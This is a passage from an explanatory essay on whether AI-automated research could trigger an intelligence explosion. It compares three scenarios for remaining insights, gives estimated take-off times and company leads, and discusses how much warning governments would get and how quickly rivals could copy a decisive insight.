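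Developers may also run short of data. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. Models can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is much harder in fields like biology. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI will probably need new paradigms to learn more from each piece of data. People learn from far less data than current models do, so researchers may well have missed a large insight into how to do this. Without such an insight, the shortage would slow ordinary progress.

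### Is the loop too weak to sustain itself?

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. On a simple reading, this means that each gain now leads to a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large, so all the later gains together add only 11 to 25 percent to the first one (0.1/0.9 to 0.2/0.8).

Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's records of how its agents do on real research tasks. In the first seven months of 2026, the agents reached 80 percent success without help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Naam converted GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores into a task length of about four hours, 16 times as long. Some gap is to be expected because the tasks differ, but this one is large enough to cast doubt on forecasts based only on benchmarks.

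These records are already somewhat out of date, since by October OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration also points to a stronger loop. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, as METR guessed, it made progress 1.72 times as fast. On the same simple reading, this implies that each gain leads to another 42 percent as large (1/(1 − 0.42) = 1.72). The loop would then need to be only about 2.4 times as strong to sustain itself. This comparison is very rough because it treats all of AI's help to human researchers as part of the loop.

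Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that supports Naam's side. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, but every model in this section already assumes that, so the disagreement is about how quickly they do. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but think the newest systems are probably getting close.

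The dispute is also partly about definitions. METR (2026) notes that people define recursive self-improvement in very different ways, which has caused a lot of confusion. Naam asks whether the loop could keep going by itself. Even if it couldn't, a company that adds chips and staff every year could progress very fast.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones. In the terms used above, *p* would be low, and millions of agents would speed up research less than their number suggests. Naam finds it harder to say whether groups of agents could produce conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that a runaway loop is possible without a major one. Davidson and Houlden are much more optimistic about the loop, but have a similar doubt about their most extreme outcome.

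### Three cases compared

At today's pace, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take nearly four years. How long would it take if AI had just taken over all AI research, the first doubling took a month, and *p* were 0.3?

Take-off speed depends on which insights remain. In the first case, they are all small and the supply is running out, so *r* is 0.7. In the second, many medium-sized ones remain, each worth perhaps a threefold or tenfold gain, and *r* is 1.3. In the third, one insight brings the whole thousandfold gain. The size of insights does not determine *r*, because small ones could support rapid growth if there were enough of them. The first case therefore makes two separate assumptions, that the remaining insights are small and that they are running out.

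The table also shows how far ahead the leading company would be of a rival that automates its research three months later, if neither learns from the other.

| | Small insights, running out | Many middling insights | One decisive insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 15 months | 8 months | The search, then hours to months of training |
| Lead when the rival starts | 7-fold | 9-fold | Depends on when the leader finds it |
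| Lead after the leader's first year | 3-fold | 56-fold | About 1,000-fold if only the leader has it |

If the insights are small, the rival gains ground because the leader runs into the harder ideas first. If there are many middling insights, a three-month head start grows into a 56-fold lead, worth more than two years of ordinary software progress. Ord likewise warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Luck would also matter more with middling insights, since a rival that found a tenfold improvement first could overtake the leader.

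No one can predict when a decisive insight will be found. People might find it before AI takes over the research, AI might find it in the first week after that, or it might never be found. If the apple-picking model is right, it could also stay out of reach until a new generation of AI arrives and then be found quickly.

AI could improve very quickly after the discovery. If a company's best model took three months to train, a thousandfold reduction in the compute needed would let the company train an equally good one in about two hours on the same chips. Another three-month run would then achieve what would previously have required a thousand times as much compute.

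It is less clear whether progress would stay fast after the jump. If the insight also let models run on a thousandth of the compute, the company could have a thousand times as many AI researchers. With a *p* of 0.3, research would go about eight times as fast (1,000^0.3), provided that the remaining ideas were no harder to find than before. But if the insight used up as many opportunities as ten ordinary doublings would, research would go only 1.6 times as fast, even with an *r* of 1.3. A decisive insight would therefore speed up take-off most if it opened up a new area of research.

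### How much warning each case would give

With small insights, governments and rivals would probably have more than a year to see large changes coming, but with middling ones they might not recognize the acceleration in time. On the assumptions above, the second doubling takes 33 days if *r* is 0.7 and 29 days if it is 1.3, and no current measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. The difference is clear by the fifth doubling, which takes 43 days if *r* is 0.7 and 25 days if it is 1.3, but the accelerating company would then be four and a half months into an eight-month process.

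Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading for an explosion. Capabilities might grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. That would be alarming, but if the pattern continued, growth would never reach the runaway form seen in the simplest models. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each generation takes them.

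People outside the companies would also find out late, because developers use their best models internally first. METR published its evidence of Anthropic's acceleration about a year after the acceleration began. With a similar delay, the eight months in the second case would be over before outsiders saw the evidence. Chan and colleagues want companies to report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast their software is becoming more efficient. These reports would help most in the second case, but only if companies made them every few weeks.

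A decisive insight might not show up in any trend beforehand. Its discoverers would learn of it from their own experiments, and outsiders might hear nothing until the company released a product. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would not help much, because if the insight cut compute requirements a thousandfold, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²³, well below the usual threshold for such rules. Outsiders would have more warning of an insight that worked only at large scale, because the company would first have to run large experiments for months.

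### How fast rivals could copy the insight

Small insights are tedious to copy because a company may rely on hundreds of them, but a rival loses very little by missing any one. Overall, openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Medium-sized insights can spread in about the same time. DeepSeek, for example, seemed to catch up with o1 about that quickly.

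A decisive insight could be the easiest to steal, because one employee might be able to explain it in an afternoon. Few organizations could make full use of it today. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* counts two or perhaps three companies with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. But a thousandfold saving would let many more compete, because a training run that costs $170 million today would cost $170,000, which thousands of companies and many criminal groups could afford.

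The leader might also keep the insight to itself for a while. In the earlier example of a rival searching independently, it had a 44 percent chance of doing so for a year. Even a rival that copied the insight quickly might still be behind. If the insight made the leader's research eight times as fast, and a rival copied it after four months, the leader would have done 32 months of research at the rival's old pace while the rival did four. The rival would then have the insight but not the other discoveries that the leader had made with it.
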